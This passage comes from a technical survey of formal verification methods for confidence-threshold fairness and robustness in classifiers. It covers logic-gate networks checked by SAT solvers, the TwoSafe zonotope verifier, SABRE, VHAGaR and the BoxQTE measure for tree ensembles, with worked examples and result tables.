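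The certificate above 0.999 is much harder to accept. According to the paper, the solver certifies a threshold for a three-class network by running at that threshold minus 0.171. (The 0.171 omits the 2δ, which is another 0.01.) To certify 0.999, it would have run at 0.828 and found nothing. But that search should have found the counterexample with a confidence of 0.969. Its other two scores add up to 0.031. The lower bound on its confidence is smallest if one rival class has all 0.031, which gives 0.969/(0.969 + 2 × 0.031), or 0.94. After the largest possible error from the segments, the approximate confidence is still at least 0.93, far above 0.828, so a complete solver should have returned "sat".

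Perhaps the solver ran at 0.999 itself, as the table seems to suggest. That would resolve the contradiction, but the proof would then cover no inputs. By the paper's own theorem, a proof at 0.999 applies only to inputs with a true confidence above 0.999 + 0.18, and confidence cannot exceed 1. Even the error from the segments alone, which can reach 0.005, is five times the distance from 0.999 to 1.

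Neither reading supports the claim that the network is certainly fair above 0.999. The claim may still be true, and an error in the description or the table could explain the mismatch. The linear test of Teuber and colleagues would suit this case well. For three classes and κ = 0.999, it accepts only inputs with a true confidence of at least 0.998, so the known counterexample would not interfere with the proof.

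Even if the certificate is correct, the solver took almost three hours to produce it for a network with at most a few dozen neurons. Athavale and colleagues planned to improve the softmax approximation and add pruning like Fairify's. They later scaled robustness verification to networks with hundreds of neurons by directly tracking the difference between the two copies of the network.

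## Networks built from logic gates, checked exactly by a SAT solver

The 2024 verifier has to approximate softmax because its solver cannot handle exponentials. In 2025, Kresse and colleagues avoided the approximation by changing the classifier. Their networks consist of logic gates that pass only zeros and ones, and the score of a class is the number of ones that its gates produce. A solver can compare these whole numbers exactly, so it can check the threshold κ without approximation error. However, the network receives each person's features only in coarse steps, and "confidence" no longer means what it does with softmax.

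### Training a network of gates

A logic gate takes two bits and returns one bit. AND returns 1 if both inputs are 1, OR returns 1 if at least one is, and XOR returns 1 if exactly one is. There are 16 possible gates, because each of the four input pairs can lead to either 0 or 1.

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) showed how to train layers of such gates. Each gate takes two outputs of the previous layer as inputs. These connections have no weights and are chosen randomly before training, so the network learns only which of the 16 gates to put in each position.

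Standard training improves a network through many tiny adjustments, but a logic gate can't change gradually from AND to OR. Petersen and colleagues therefore treat signals as probabilities during training, so they can take any value between 0 and 1. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each gate position in the network holds a mixture of all 16 two-input gates, and training changes the proportions. For example, if the inputs are 0.9 and 0.8 and the mixture is 70% AND, 20% OR and 10% XOR, the three gates return 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26, and the position outputs their weighted average, 0.726.

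After training, each position keeps only the gate with the largest share. Most positions have nearly settled on one gate by then, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this step changed accuracy by less than 0.1%. A later paper, *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), describes a way to represent the choice of gate that needs a quarter of the parameters and 8.5 times fewer training steps.

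The last layer's 256 gates are split between the two classes, 128 each, and the network predicts the class whose gates output more ones. Petersen and colleagues trained a network of this width on the Adult dataset, with 1,280 gates in five layers. It was 84.8% accurate, compared with 84.9% for a neural network with 3,810 parameters. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, also reached 84.8%, so Adult is not a demanding test of what gates can learn.

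### Confidence as a share of the ones

Kresse and colleagues define confidence as the winning class's share of all the ones in the last layer. If cᵢ is the count for class i, then

conf(x) = max(c₁, …, cₙ) / (c₁ + … + cₙ)

An applicant with 40 ones for "approve" and 10 for "reject" gets a loan with confidence 40/50, or 0.8.

The usual practice, which Rüttgers and colleagues describe, is to treat the counts as the inputs to softmax. Petersen and colleagues do this during training, after dividing the counts by a constant τ, which is about 13.3 for their Adult network. With two classes, softmax depends on the difference between the counts, whereas the share depends on their ratio. The two measures can disagree widely about the same applicant:

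| Ones for "approve" | Ones for "reject" | Share of the ones | Softmax, τ = 13.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

For a share above 0.8, the winning class needs more than four times as many ones as the losing class. For a softmax score above 0.8, it needs a lead of at least 19 ones, whatever the totals. A certificate at κ = 0.8 therefore covers different people in the two settings, and the smallest safe κ of a gate network can't be compared with that of an ordinary neural network.

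The first row of the table shows the main weakness of the share. An applicant whose input switches on only one output gate gets the highest possible confidence on almost no evidence. If changing the applicant's gender switches that gate off and switches on one for the other class, the property fails at every κ below 1. Softmax would treat this applicant as a near-tie and exempt them. A few such inputs could push the smallest safe κ to the top of the scale, even if the network fairly treats everyone with a large lead.

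Adding classes lowers the winner's share. With counts of 50, 10, 10, 10 and 10, the winner has a share of 0.56, but softmax with the same τ gives 0.83. The share also differs from the quantity that training optimises. A softmax loss favours a large lead, and a lead of 60 gives the same loss whether the totals are 120 and 60 or 60 and 0. Under the new definition, the confidence is 0.67 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

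### Turning people into bits

A gate network accepts only bits as input, so Kresse and colleagues first sort the values of each numerical feature into at most 20 buckets. They write the bucket in thermometer code, in which each bit records whether the value has reached a certain level. Petersen and colleagues encode colour the same way, with three bits for four levels of brightness.

Take an income from 0 to 1,000 and, to keep the example short, only five buckets. Four bits record whether the income has reached 200, 400, 600 and 800:

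| Income | Code |
|---|---|
| 0–199 | 0000 |
| 200–399 | 1000 |
| 400–599 | 1100 |
| 600–799 | 1110 |
| 800–1,000 | 1111 |

The tolerance ε is now a number of bits. With ε = 1, an applicant with the code 1100 may have a partner with 1000, 1100 or 1110. In logic, the rule is that if bit k + ε is 1 for one applicant, bit k must be 1 for the other. The code 1111 fails as a partner for 1100 because its fourth bit is 1 and the third bit of 1100 is 0.

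Categories such as employment status use one-hot code, which has one bit per category and sets exactly one of them to 1.

The buckets limit what the network can learn, because it cannot distinguish an income of 401 from one of 599. They also change the meaning of a tolerance. Even when ε is 0, the check treats people with these two incomes as identical because they have the same code, but it does not compare people with incomes of 599 and 600, whose codes differ.

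Finer buckets reduce this problem but don't remove it. Twenty equal buckets on the same scale would each be 50 wide. The loan example in the first section allows income to change by 5, which can move it into a neighboring bucket, so ε must be one bit. But one bit also covers any change up to 50, and the network gives the same answer everywhere within a bucket. Tolerances of 5 and 50 are therefore the same requirement for this network. A bank that wants to allow only for small recording errors has to prove as much as one comparing people whose incomes differ by a whole bucket.

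Later networks may need fewer buckets. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a design that learns the connections between gates and where to place the bucket edges. It could put those edges where they matter most for the decision. One bit would then stand for different amounts of money at different incomes, so whoever sets the tolerance would have to check each bucket.

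### One formula for two applicants

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and searches for values that make the formula true. Logic gates translate directly into such a formula. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, three rules are enough: if c is true then a is true, if c is true then b is true, and if a and b are both true then c is true.

Kresse and colleagues encode two copies of the network in this way, one for x and one for x′. They add rules for valid codes, which exclude applicants who belong to two categories at once, and rules for the tolerances and the sensitive attribute. The formula must also count the outputs equal to 1 for each class to determine which class wins in each copy.

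It does this with sorting networks, which are fixed arrangements of comparators that each take two values and put the larger first. For bits, the larger value is a OR b and the smaller is a AND b, so each comparator adds two gates. If a class's output bits are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the sorted result is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The bit in position k is 1 exactly when the class has at least k ones. One class has a higher count than another if its sorted list has a 1 in some position where the other list has a 0.

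This counting can take more gates than the classifier itself. Batcher's odd-even merge sort, a well-known sorting network, needs 1,471 comparators to sort 128 bits, and each class in each copy needs its own network.

The confidence condition also becomes a comparison of whole numbers, which requires no approximation of a curve and no subtraction from κ. For κ = 0.8, the winner's count must be more than four times the combined count of all other classes. If the formula sorts the other classes' bits together, it can express this as a list of rules: if the others have at least one 1, the winner has at least five; if they have at least two, the winner has at least nine; and so on.

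The check is exact because it works on counts, and its exactness doesn't depend on the share formula. Kresse and colleagues could have kept the softmax definition for their two-class networks. With two classes, a softmax threshold of 0.8 is equivalent to a lead of at least 19 ones, which the sorted lists can express equally well. This would be harder with more classes, because the required lead depends on all the other counts.

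The last condition requires the two copies to choose different classes, which the paper encodes with variables that mark the winning class in each copy. As printed, the formula requires only that any class marked as the winner has the highest count. The solver could then leave the real winner unmarked and treat two identical answers as different. To prevent this, the formula must also mark at least one class as the winner in each copy. Omitting this rule would create false counterexamples but never a false certificate. The program presumably includes it, since otherwise nearly every applicant the network classifies confidently would count as a counterexample.

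### Five tasks and at most 900 gates

Kresse and colleagues tested the method on Adult, German Credit, COMPAS, Law School and a five-class version of Adult that they built. The five-class task is useful because the 2024 softmax approximation has a large error with that many classes. The networks have three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, so the largest has 900. They were checked with Kissat, a general-purpose SAT solver.

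These networks have more units than the few dozen neurons in the 2024 experiments, but a gate computes far less than a neuron. Petersen and colleagues estimate that a circuit for adding or multiplying two 32-bit decimal numbers usually needs at least 1,000 gates, and a neuron performs one multiplication for each of its inputs. The largest network that Kresse and colleagues tried to verify has fewer than 1,000 gates. Gate networks for images are far larger. Rüttgers and colleagues mention one with just under 29 million gates, and *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) reports training networks up to 150 layers deep. Networks for tabular data can be much closer in size to those tested, as Petersen's Adult network had only 1,280 gates.

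The small networks lost little accuracy. On Adult, Kresse and colleagues report 82.6%, against 83.4% for the conventional model in their comparison. Both figures are well above the roughly 75% that a classifier gets by predicting a low income for everyone.

### The fairness experiments set ε to zero

As Athavale and colleagues had done for robustness, Kresse and colleagues looked for the smallest safe κ for each sensitive attribute. Their encoding covers the joint property, ε-κ-fairness, but all their fairness experiments set ε to 0, so they test only attribute-flip fairness with a confidence threshold. The 2024 fairness table appears to have the same limitation, so neither study shows how high κ must be when the group and the other features change together.

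The smallest safe κ depends on how many output gates the sensitive attribute can affect. With two inputs per gate and three layers, an output gate depends on at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 input bits. If the input has 80 bits and the connections are random, each input bit can reach at most about a tenth of the output gates on average. Changing one attribute leaves most of the count unchanged, so it cannot overturn a large lead. Only decisions with a narrow lead are at risk, and some of these have high confidence because very few output gates output a one.

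With a tolerance of ε = 1, every numerical feature may move by one bit at the same time as the group changes, and together these bits can reach many more output gates. A threshold that is high enough when only the group changes may therefore be too low for the joint property.

Runtimes measured at ε = 0 don't carry over to positive tolerances either. When ε is 0, the two applicants' bits differ only in the sensitive attribute. Every gate that doesn't depend on that attribute has the same value in both copies, and a solver can take advantage of this. A positive tolerance lets many of these gates differ, so the solver has more combinations to rule out.

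On German Credit, the solver ran out of time for some networks even at ε = 0. According to the paper's text, these were the networks with more than 100 gates per layer, although the caption for the gender results mentions one with 150 that finished. The number of features is a likely cause. The original German Credit data have 20, compared with seven in Kresse's version of Adult, so the solver has many more possible applicants to rule out. The networks that timed out have neither a certificate at the threshold in question nor a counterexample.

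### Robustness in separate experiments

Kresse and colleagues also report separate results for ε-κ-robustness. These experiments must have used a tolerance of at least one bit, because at ε = 0 the two inputs would be the same and every network would pass. They test the half of the joint property that the fairness experiments leave out, but not the two halves together.

The two results together imply the joint property in one case. If a network is robust above some confidence threshold κ, and changing the sensitive attribute alone never changes its answer at any confidence, then the joint property holds above the same κ. The argument is the same as for the German Credit network of 2024.

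If fairness also needs a confidence threshold, this argument fails, and the solver has to check the joint property directly. It can do this with the existing encoding, using a fairness query with ε set to one bit or more and the same test that some applicant's confidence exceeds κ.

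## TwoSafe: larger networks, and a rule that counts only pairs of confident predictions

Gate networks allow an exact check, but most classifiers are ordinary neural networks, and the 2024 verifier could handle only very small ones. In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues presented TwoSafe, which proves ε-κ-robustness for ordinary networks with up to 500 ReLU units. It encloses everything two copies of the network can output in a simple geometric shape, instead of searching through the on-off patterns of their ReLU units. They also proposed a weaker property that counts two different answers as a violation only if the classifier is confident about both.

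### Following a set of inputs through a network

The shape is a zonotope, which consists of a centre and a list of directions, along each of which a point may move by an amount between −1 and 1. It is a simple case of the star set, the shape FairNNV uses, which can also have more complicated limits on those amounts.

Athavale and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. One hidden ReLU unit receives x₁ + x₂, the other receives x₁ − x₂, and the output is the sum of what the two units return. The zonotope for the inputs is

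x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁

x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂

where e₁ and e₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1. The calculation then goes layer by layer:

1. The first unit receives 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which lies between 0 and 2. The second receives 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, which lies between −1 and 1.
2. The first unit never receives a negative number, so it passes its input on unchanged. The second may be on or off. A zonotope cannot follow that bend, so the method replaces the unit's output with 0.5 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.5e₃. The new term e₃ covers the error.
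3. The output is the sum, 1.5 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.5e₃. The three coefficients add up to 1.5, so the output lies between 0 and 3.

The true range is 0 to 2, because the output always equals the larger of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁. Part of the excess arises because the error term in step 2 is twice as large as it needs to be. The tightest version with the same slope gives a range of 0 to 2.5, and the remaining excess comes from the method itself. The method adds one term for each undecided ReLU, whereas an exact solver may have to consider two separate cases. But the zonotope contains outputs that the network can never produce, so the method, like FairNNV, may fail to prove a true property.

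### Tracking the difference between two runs

Robustness concerns two inputs, each run through its own copy of the network. Calculating a zonotope for each copy and subtracting gives a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. For example, suppose the two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each feature, and each copy's output lies between 0 and 3. The ranges alone allow the outputs to differ by 3.

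Following the difference between the copies through the network gives a much tighter bound. The inputs to each hidden unit can differ by at most 0.2 between the copies. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the final outputs differ by at most 0.4. The true maximum difference between the outputs is 0.2.

Subtracting the two zonotopes as formulas, rather than as ranges, doesn't solve the problem. Each copy adds its own error term at the undecided ReLU, and the two terms vary independently. If both copies receive exactly the same input, the real difference is zero, but the subtraction leaves 0.5e₃′ − 0.5e₃″, which could be anything from −1 to 1.

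A differential zonotope is a third zonotope that encloses the difference between the two runs and moves through the network alongside the other two. In a linear layer with weights W, a difference Δ becomes WΔ because the biases cancel. At a ReLU, the method uses the existing bounds on the difference to limit the new error. If the difference was zero before the ReLU, it stays zero.

Teuber and colleagues had developed this technique to compare two versions of a network on the same input. Robustness needs the reverse, one network with two different inputs, and Athavale and colleagues show that the obvious ways to describe such a pair all fail. Take one feature between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1:

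- If both inputs share the same formula, 0.5 + 0.5e₁, they are always equal. The proof would ignore every pair that matters.
- If each has its own formula, 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and 0.5 + 0.5e₂, they can be up to 1 apart, so the tolerance is lost. Putting the tolerance into a separate difference term restores it but breaks the link between that term and the inputs, which makes the later bounds looser.
- If the second input is the first plus a step of up to 0.1, it can range from −0.1 to 1.1. The tool may then report a counterexample outside the valid range.

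Their solution is the halo form. Both inputs start from a shared base point, and each takes its own step of up to half the tolerance:

x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05a

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05b

x − x′ = 0.05a − 0.05b

Here p, a and b each range from −1 to 1. The base point lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so neither input can leave the valid range. The two steps together never exceed 0.1. The form covers exactly the permitted pairs.

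If the enclosure is too loose for a proof, TwoSafe splits the problem in two and tries again. It cuts the range of p, a or b. If it cuts p at zero, the base points fall into two halves, but each input can still step 0.05 past the cut, so the halves overlap slightly and no pair is lost. Cutting the feature's range at 0.5 for both copies would lose the pair 0.49 and 0.51, because the two values are on opposite sides of the cut.

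### The final check and its proof

At the output, TwoSafe looks for a violation with linear programs, which are sets of linear conditions that a solver can check quickly. For every two different classes j and k, it asks whether the enclosure contains a pair of outputs such that:

- in the first copy, class j leads every other class by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ));
- in the second copy, class k has the highest output;
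- the gap between the two copies' outputs agrees with the differential zonotope.

The first condition is the linear test of Teuber and colleagues, which replaces the softmax approximation of 2024. The second uses the raw outputs of the second copy, so it avoids the assumption about the confidence of x′ that left a gap in the 2024 proof. With five classes there are 20 such programs. If none has a solution, that part of the input space is safe. If one does, TwoSafe runs the candidate pair through the real network and reports a counterexample only if the pair violates the property. Otherwise it splits that part of the input space. Unlike its predecessor, TwoSafe never reports a false counterexample, but it may run out of time without an answer.

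Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check two steps of the soundness argument: that the halo form covers exactly the permitted pairs, and that splitting loses none of them. They proved by hand that the linear programs miss no violation and that the whole algorithm is sound. For the passage through the layers, they rely on earlier theorems by Teuber and colleagues. The Isabelle proof therefore covers the encoding of pairs, which is the new and error-prone part of the method, but not the program itself, which is written in Julia and uses a commercial solver, Gurobi.

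### The symmetric property

The original property forbids any change of answer near a confident input, however unsure the classifier is about the changed input. Athavale and colleagues consider this too strict for some uses and add a second confidence condition:

for all x, x′: if d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ for every feature i, conf(x) > κ and conf(x′) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

They call this property symmetric and the original one asymmetric.

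A network that has the original property at κ also has the symmetric property at κ and at every higher threshold. If two inputs are within the tolerances and both have confidence above κ or any higher threshold, the original property applies because the first input is confident, so both get the same class.

The reverse does not hold. For example, a network with one feature x and the two outputs x and 0 chooses the first class when x is positive and the second when x is negative. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than about 1.10 away from zero. With κ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, no pair breaks the symmetric property, because two confident inputs of different classes are always at least about 2.2 apart. But the network puts 1.1 in the first class with confidence just above 0.75, and −0.4 in the second class with confidence 0.60. These inputs are 1.5 apart, so they break the original property.

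In the example, switching to the symmetric property lowers the smallest safe threshold for ε = 1.5 from 0.82 to 0.68. A violation of the original property requires only a step from a confident input to the decision boundary, while a violation of the symmetric one requires a step twice as long, to the confident region on the other side.

The same second condition could be added to ε-κ-fairness. In the earlier illustration with two groups of applicants, the original property needs a threshold κ of 0.75, which covers half of the applicants. The symmetric version needs only 0.625, which covers 75%. This lower threshold is enough because two confident and opposite decisions differ in probability by more than 2(κ − 0.5), which is 0.25 here, and the permitted changes move the probability by at most 0.25.

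But the larger figure is for a weaker guarantee. At κ = 0.625, the earlier pair with scores of 7.2 and 5.7 violates the original property but not the symmetric one, because the classifier rejects the second applicant with a confidence of only 0.53.

Athavale and colleagues defend the omission with the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. It is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, but after a few pixels change, it answers "cat" with 60% confidence. If users discard every answer below 80% confidence, the wrong answer has no effect. A bank could similarly send every uncertain case to a loan officer. The classifier then has three outcomes (approve, reject and refer), and the symmetric property guarantees that no two similar applicants get opposite automatic decisions. This resembles the abstaining networks of Leino and colleagues, in which two close inputs conflict only if the network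 abstains on neither.

The defence depends on what happens to the uncertain cases. If the bank acts on every answer, one applicant can get a loan while a near-identical one is refused, without violating the certificate. A spam filter has the same problem, because an email that changes from a confident "spam" to an unconfident "not spam" still reaches the inbox. The bank's cut-off for referral must also be at least as high as the certified κ. If the certificate holds at 0.9 and the bank refers only cases below 0.7, two similar applicants can still get opposite automatic decisions.

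A bank that refers every uncertain case to an officer may still treat groups unequally, because the symmetric property allows the classifier to approve men at once and refer otherwise identical women. Referred applicants face a delay and perhaps more paperwork, and the certificate does not cover the officer's final decision. This seems acceptable when the goal is robustness against small errors in the data, but the original property is the better default for fairness. A symmetric certificate of fairness is useful only with a good account of what the officers do.

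### Results on four networks

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks and gave each query two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Network | Task | Inputs | ReLU units | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | Predict who passes the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| LHC | Sort particles in real time at CERN | 16 | 80 | 5 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 5 | 300 | 5 |
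| HAR | Recognise activities such as walking from sensor data | 561 | 500 | 6 |

They also ran their 2024 tool on the same networks. The next table gives the verdicts and times in seconds. "False" means the tool reported a counterexample that was not real.

| Network | ε | κ | Original property, 2024 tool | Original property, TwoSafe | Symmetric property, TwoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 2.2 | proved, 1.3 | proved, 2.0 |
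| Law School | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 2.0 | proved, 1.5 | proved, 2.0 |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 | false, 1.5 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | false, 1.3 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | false, 1.2 | timeout | proved, 58 |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | false, 1.3 | proved, 0.7 | proved, 38 |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | timeout | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.4 |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | timeout | proved, 6,914 |
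| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | timeout | proved, 6,742 | proved, 6,355 |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | timeout | proved, 182 | proved, 146 |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 | out of memory | proved, 1.4 to 2.4 | proved, 6 to 12 |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | out of memory | counterexample, 11 |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | out of memory | out of memory | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | out of memory | timeout | timeout |
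| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | out of memory | timeout | proved, 11 |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | out of memory | proved, 2.5 | proved, 7 |

The 2024 tool succeeded only on the tiny Law School network, where TwoSafe was barely faster. An extended version of it did no better on the symmetric property.

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. TwoSafe checked the original property on HAR in less than three seconds at the smaller tolerance, but timed out at κ = 0.8 on LHC, which has less than a sixth as many ReLU units. The HAR network's developers trained it with L1 regularisation, which pushes weights towards zero and makes verification easier. TwoSafe proved every HAR result without splitting. On ACAS Xu, it needed 2,838 splits for the symmetric property at κ = 0.99 and 168,798 at κ = 0.6.

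The tolerances are small. The HAR features run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of each feature's range. In the loan example, where income runs from 0 to 1,000, the same proportion would be a change of 5. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the original property only for κ = 0.99.

The ACAS Xu results also cover less than "global" suggests. The features are scaled from −1 to 1, but the certified region is a box in which three of the five features vary by only 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05. TwoSafe found inputs with confidence above the threshold for the other three networks, but it found none in this box.

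The table shows that for HAR at ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.6, TwoSafe ran out of memory on the original property but found a counterexample to the symmetric one. Any pair that breaks the symmetric property also breaks the original, so the network fails both.

A proof of the original property also implies the symmetric one, so it makes sense to try the original first. At LHC's threshold of 0.9, proving the original property took 0.7 seconds, and TwoSafe spent another 38 seconds on the symmetric one.

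TwoSafe proved the symmetric property in three settings where it ran out of time trying to prove the original. Athavale and colleagues take this as a sign that the original property is too strict, but their table contains no network that demonstrably has the symmetric property and lacks the original one at the same threshold. The experiments show that the symmetric property is sometimes easier to prove, but they don't establish whether sensible networks often violate the original.

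### How large were the 2024 networks?

The 2026 paper's maximum of 15 ReLU units does not match the 50 neurons that Athavale and colleagues gave in 2024. The figure of 50 appears in both their preprint and the published version, so it is not a slip in the preprint.

The figures of 50 and 15 probably count different things. The 2024 paper treats inputs and outputs as neurons, and it encodes each category as a separate input. By that count, the Law School network has 13 neurons: four inputs, seven ReLU units and two outputs. A network with 15 ReLU units and a few dozen inputs would have about 50. Neither paper explains the difference, but this reading makes both figures correct. On this reading, the largest ReLU count rose from 15 to 500. Even if all 50 neurons had been ReLU units, the increase would be tenfold.

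### From a small shift to a change of group

TwoSafe has not been applied to fairness. All its experiments concern robustness, three of the four networks do not classify people, and Athavale and colleagues mention fairness verifiers only as related work. The tool therefore does not certify fairness and robustness together, although its method could be adapted to do so.

The halo form is the first obstacle. It lets two values differ by anything from zero to the tolerance, and the tolerance must be smaller than the feature's full range. But a sensitive attribute coded as 0 or 1, such as gender, must change by its full range. Raising the tolerance to the full range would also allow pairs of the same gender and people with a gender of 0.5, and the tool might then fail to certify a fair network because of inputs that cannot occur.

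A better way is to fix the attribute at 0 in the first copy and at 1 in the second, and use the halo form only for the other numerical features. The difference in the attribute is then a constant, which a differential zonotope can represent. With two groups, the original property requires two runs, because the confident decision may be the man's or the woman's. With k groups it requires k(k − 1) runs, and the symmetric property requires half as many. Non-sensitive categories such as employment status need similar care, since TwoSafe treats every input as a continuous number.

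The second obstacle is precision. Differential zonotopes work well because the two runs stay close together, but a jump can drive them apart. In the small network above, suppose x₁ is the sensitive attribute and jumps from 0 to 1 while x₂ moves by at most 0.1. The outputs then differ by 1 to 2, compared with at most 0.2 when both inputs move slightly.

On the other hand, fixing the attribute removes some uncertainty. The second hidden unit receives x₁ − x₂, so it is always off in the first copy and never receives a negative number in the second. Neither copy therefore needs an error term. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger, and the answer will depend on how heavily the network relies on the attribute.

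The symmetric joint property can also be proved without a new encoding, by proving ε-κ-robustness and attribute-flip fairness separately above the same κ. As the second section showed, a network with both properties can break the joint property only where it is unsure about x′, and the symmetric version does not count those pairs. TwoSafe can supply the robustness proof and another verifier the fairness proof. Both proofs must be of the original, one-sided properties, because neither symmetric version would apply when the network is unsure about the intermediate person, who has the group of x′ and the other features of x.

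### Two other ways to verify pairs

TwoSafe splits the set of inputs when its bounds are too loose. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, instead split on the difference between the two runs at a chosen neuron. Their tool, SABRE, separates the case where the neuron's input is larger in the first run from the case where it is larger in the second. In each case, linear conditions describe the ReLU's effect on the difference more tightly. In a small example, splitting on whether a neuron is on or off in one run bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference bounds it between −0.067 and 0.15.

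SABRE proves that if two inputs are within ε of each other, a chosen output changes by no more than a fixed amount δ. This property doesn't involve classes or confidence, but it can still yield a certificate with a confidence threshold. If no output changes by more than δ, the leading class can lose at most 2δ of its lead, so the network is ε-κ-robust for every κ of at least 1/(1 + e^(−2δ)), which is 0.73 for δ = 0.5. This threshold may be higher than necessary, because δ must cover the largest change anywhere, including places where the network is unsure or far from any decision boundary.

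Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, using networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. An existing method without splitting solved 115 of them, and SABRE solved another 204. Two versions that split on single neurons solved 93 and 98 beyond the first 115. SABRE did worse than both on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, mainly at the smallest tolerance. The network sizes are not comparable with TwoSafe's, because in the image problems both inputs had to lie in a small box around one given picture. Only the ACAS Xu problems covered the operating ranges from the original benchmark.

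*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) does cover every possible image. Its property resembles the original ε-κ-robustness, but it measures confidence as the top class's lead over the runner-up in the raw outputs, so it needs no softmax. The preprint appeared in February 2024, three months before that of Athavale and colleagues, so their claim that their method is the first of its kind is easier to defend for fairness than for robustness.

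The VHAGaR tool searches directly for the smallest safe threshold. It writes the two copies of the network as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a yes-or-no variable records whether each ReLU is on, and finds the largest lead that a permitted change can overturn. To reduce the work, VHAGaR identifies neurons that can only rise, only fall or stay the same under the change. It also attacks many inputs at once to find a large overturned lead early, which rules out every smaller threshold. If time runs out, it returns a lower and an upper bound on the threshold.

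Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested image networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons. After at most three hours, VHAGaR's two bounds were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, the solver behind the 2024 verifier. A gap of 1.9 can still matter, because with two classes a lead of 1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.73 and a lead of 2.9 to 0.95.

These experiments also qualify the statement by Athavale and colleagues that verifiers of global robustness were limited to "at most tens of neurons". Their paper does not compare TwoSafe with VHAGaR. A comparison would need care, because many of the input changes VHAGaR considers are much more restricted than a free shift in every feature. One blacks out a fixed square of nine pixels, so the original image completely determines the changed one.

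That restriction is a drawback for robustness but suits fairness rather well, because changing only a person's gender is also a fixed change, so the first person in a pair determines the second. VHAGaR's definition accepts any change that can be written as a function of the input and a few bounded amounts, so it could express a change of group together with a small shift in the other features. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR only on images.

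## Measuring how often the property holds in tree ensembles: BoxQTE

TwoSafe and the other verifiers with a confidence threshold return only yes or no. For most trained models the answer is no, and one counterexample does not show how often the model fails. Among the models they measured, Zhao and colleagues found failure rates as different as one input in 12 and one in 2,500. Their tool, BoxQTE, calculates the share of confident inputs for which the property holds. It works on tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees and are popular for tabular data. FairQuant and DeepGemini had calculated similar shares for neural networks, but without a confidence threshold.

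### The two measures

An input violates ε-κ-fairness if the classifier is more than κ confident about it and gives a different class to at least one permitted partner. The fairness measure is the share of confident inputs that do not violate the property:

fairness measure = 1 − (volume of violating inputs) / (volume of confident inputs)

The robustness measure uses the same calculation for ε-κ-robustness. Volume here is the product of the sizes of all the features. A continuous feature's size is the length of its range, and a categorical or integer feature's size is its number of possible values.

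An input counts once, however many violating partners it has. The classifier does not have to be confident about the partner. If no input has a confidence above κ, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, whereas a yes-or-no verifier would report that the property holds.

### The loan model as twelve boxes

All inputs that reach the same leaf of a decision tree form a box, because each test on the path to the leaf narrows the range of a single feature. If we pick one leaf from every tree, the inputs that reach all of them form a smaller box. Every tree returns a constant there, so the ensemble's predicted class and confidence are constant too.

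The three trees of the loan model have three, four and two leaves, which makes 24 combinations. Half of them are empty, since no applicant has an income both below 300 and above 600. These are the other twelve:

| Income | Race code | Age | Sum of the trees | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 300 | 0–1 | under 50 | 1.25 | approve | 0.777 |
| under 300 | 0–1 | 50 or over | −0.77 | reject | 0.684 |
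| 300–600 | 0–1 | under 50 | 2.27 | approve | 0.906 |
| 300–600 | 0–1 | 50 or over | 0.25 | approve | 0.562 |
| 600 or more | 0–1 | under 50 | 1.38 | approve | 0.799 |
| 600 or more | 0–1 | 50 or over | 1.30 | approve | 0.786 |
| under 600 | 2 | under 50 | 1.40 | approve | 0.802 |
| under 600 | 2 | 50 or over | −0.62 | reject | 0.650 |
| under 600 | 3–4 | under 50 | 2.32 | approve | 0.911 |
| under 600 | 3–4 | 50 or over | 0.30 | approve | 0.574 |
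| 600 or more | 2–4 | under 50 | 0.51 | approve | 0.625 |
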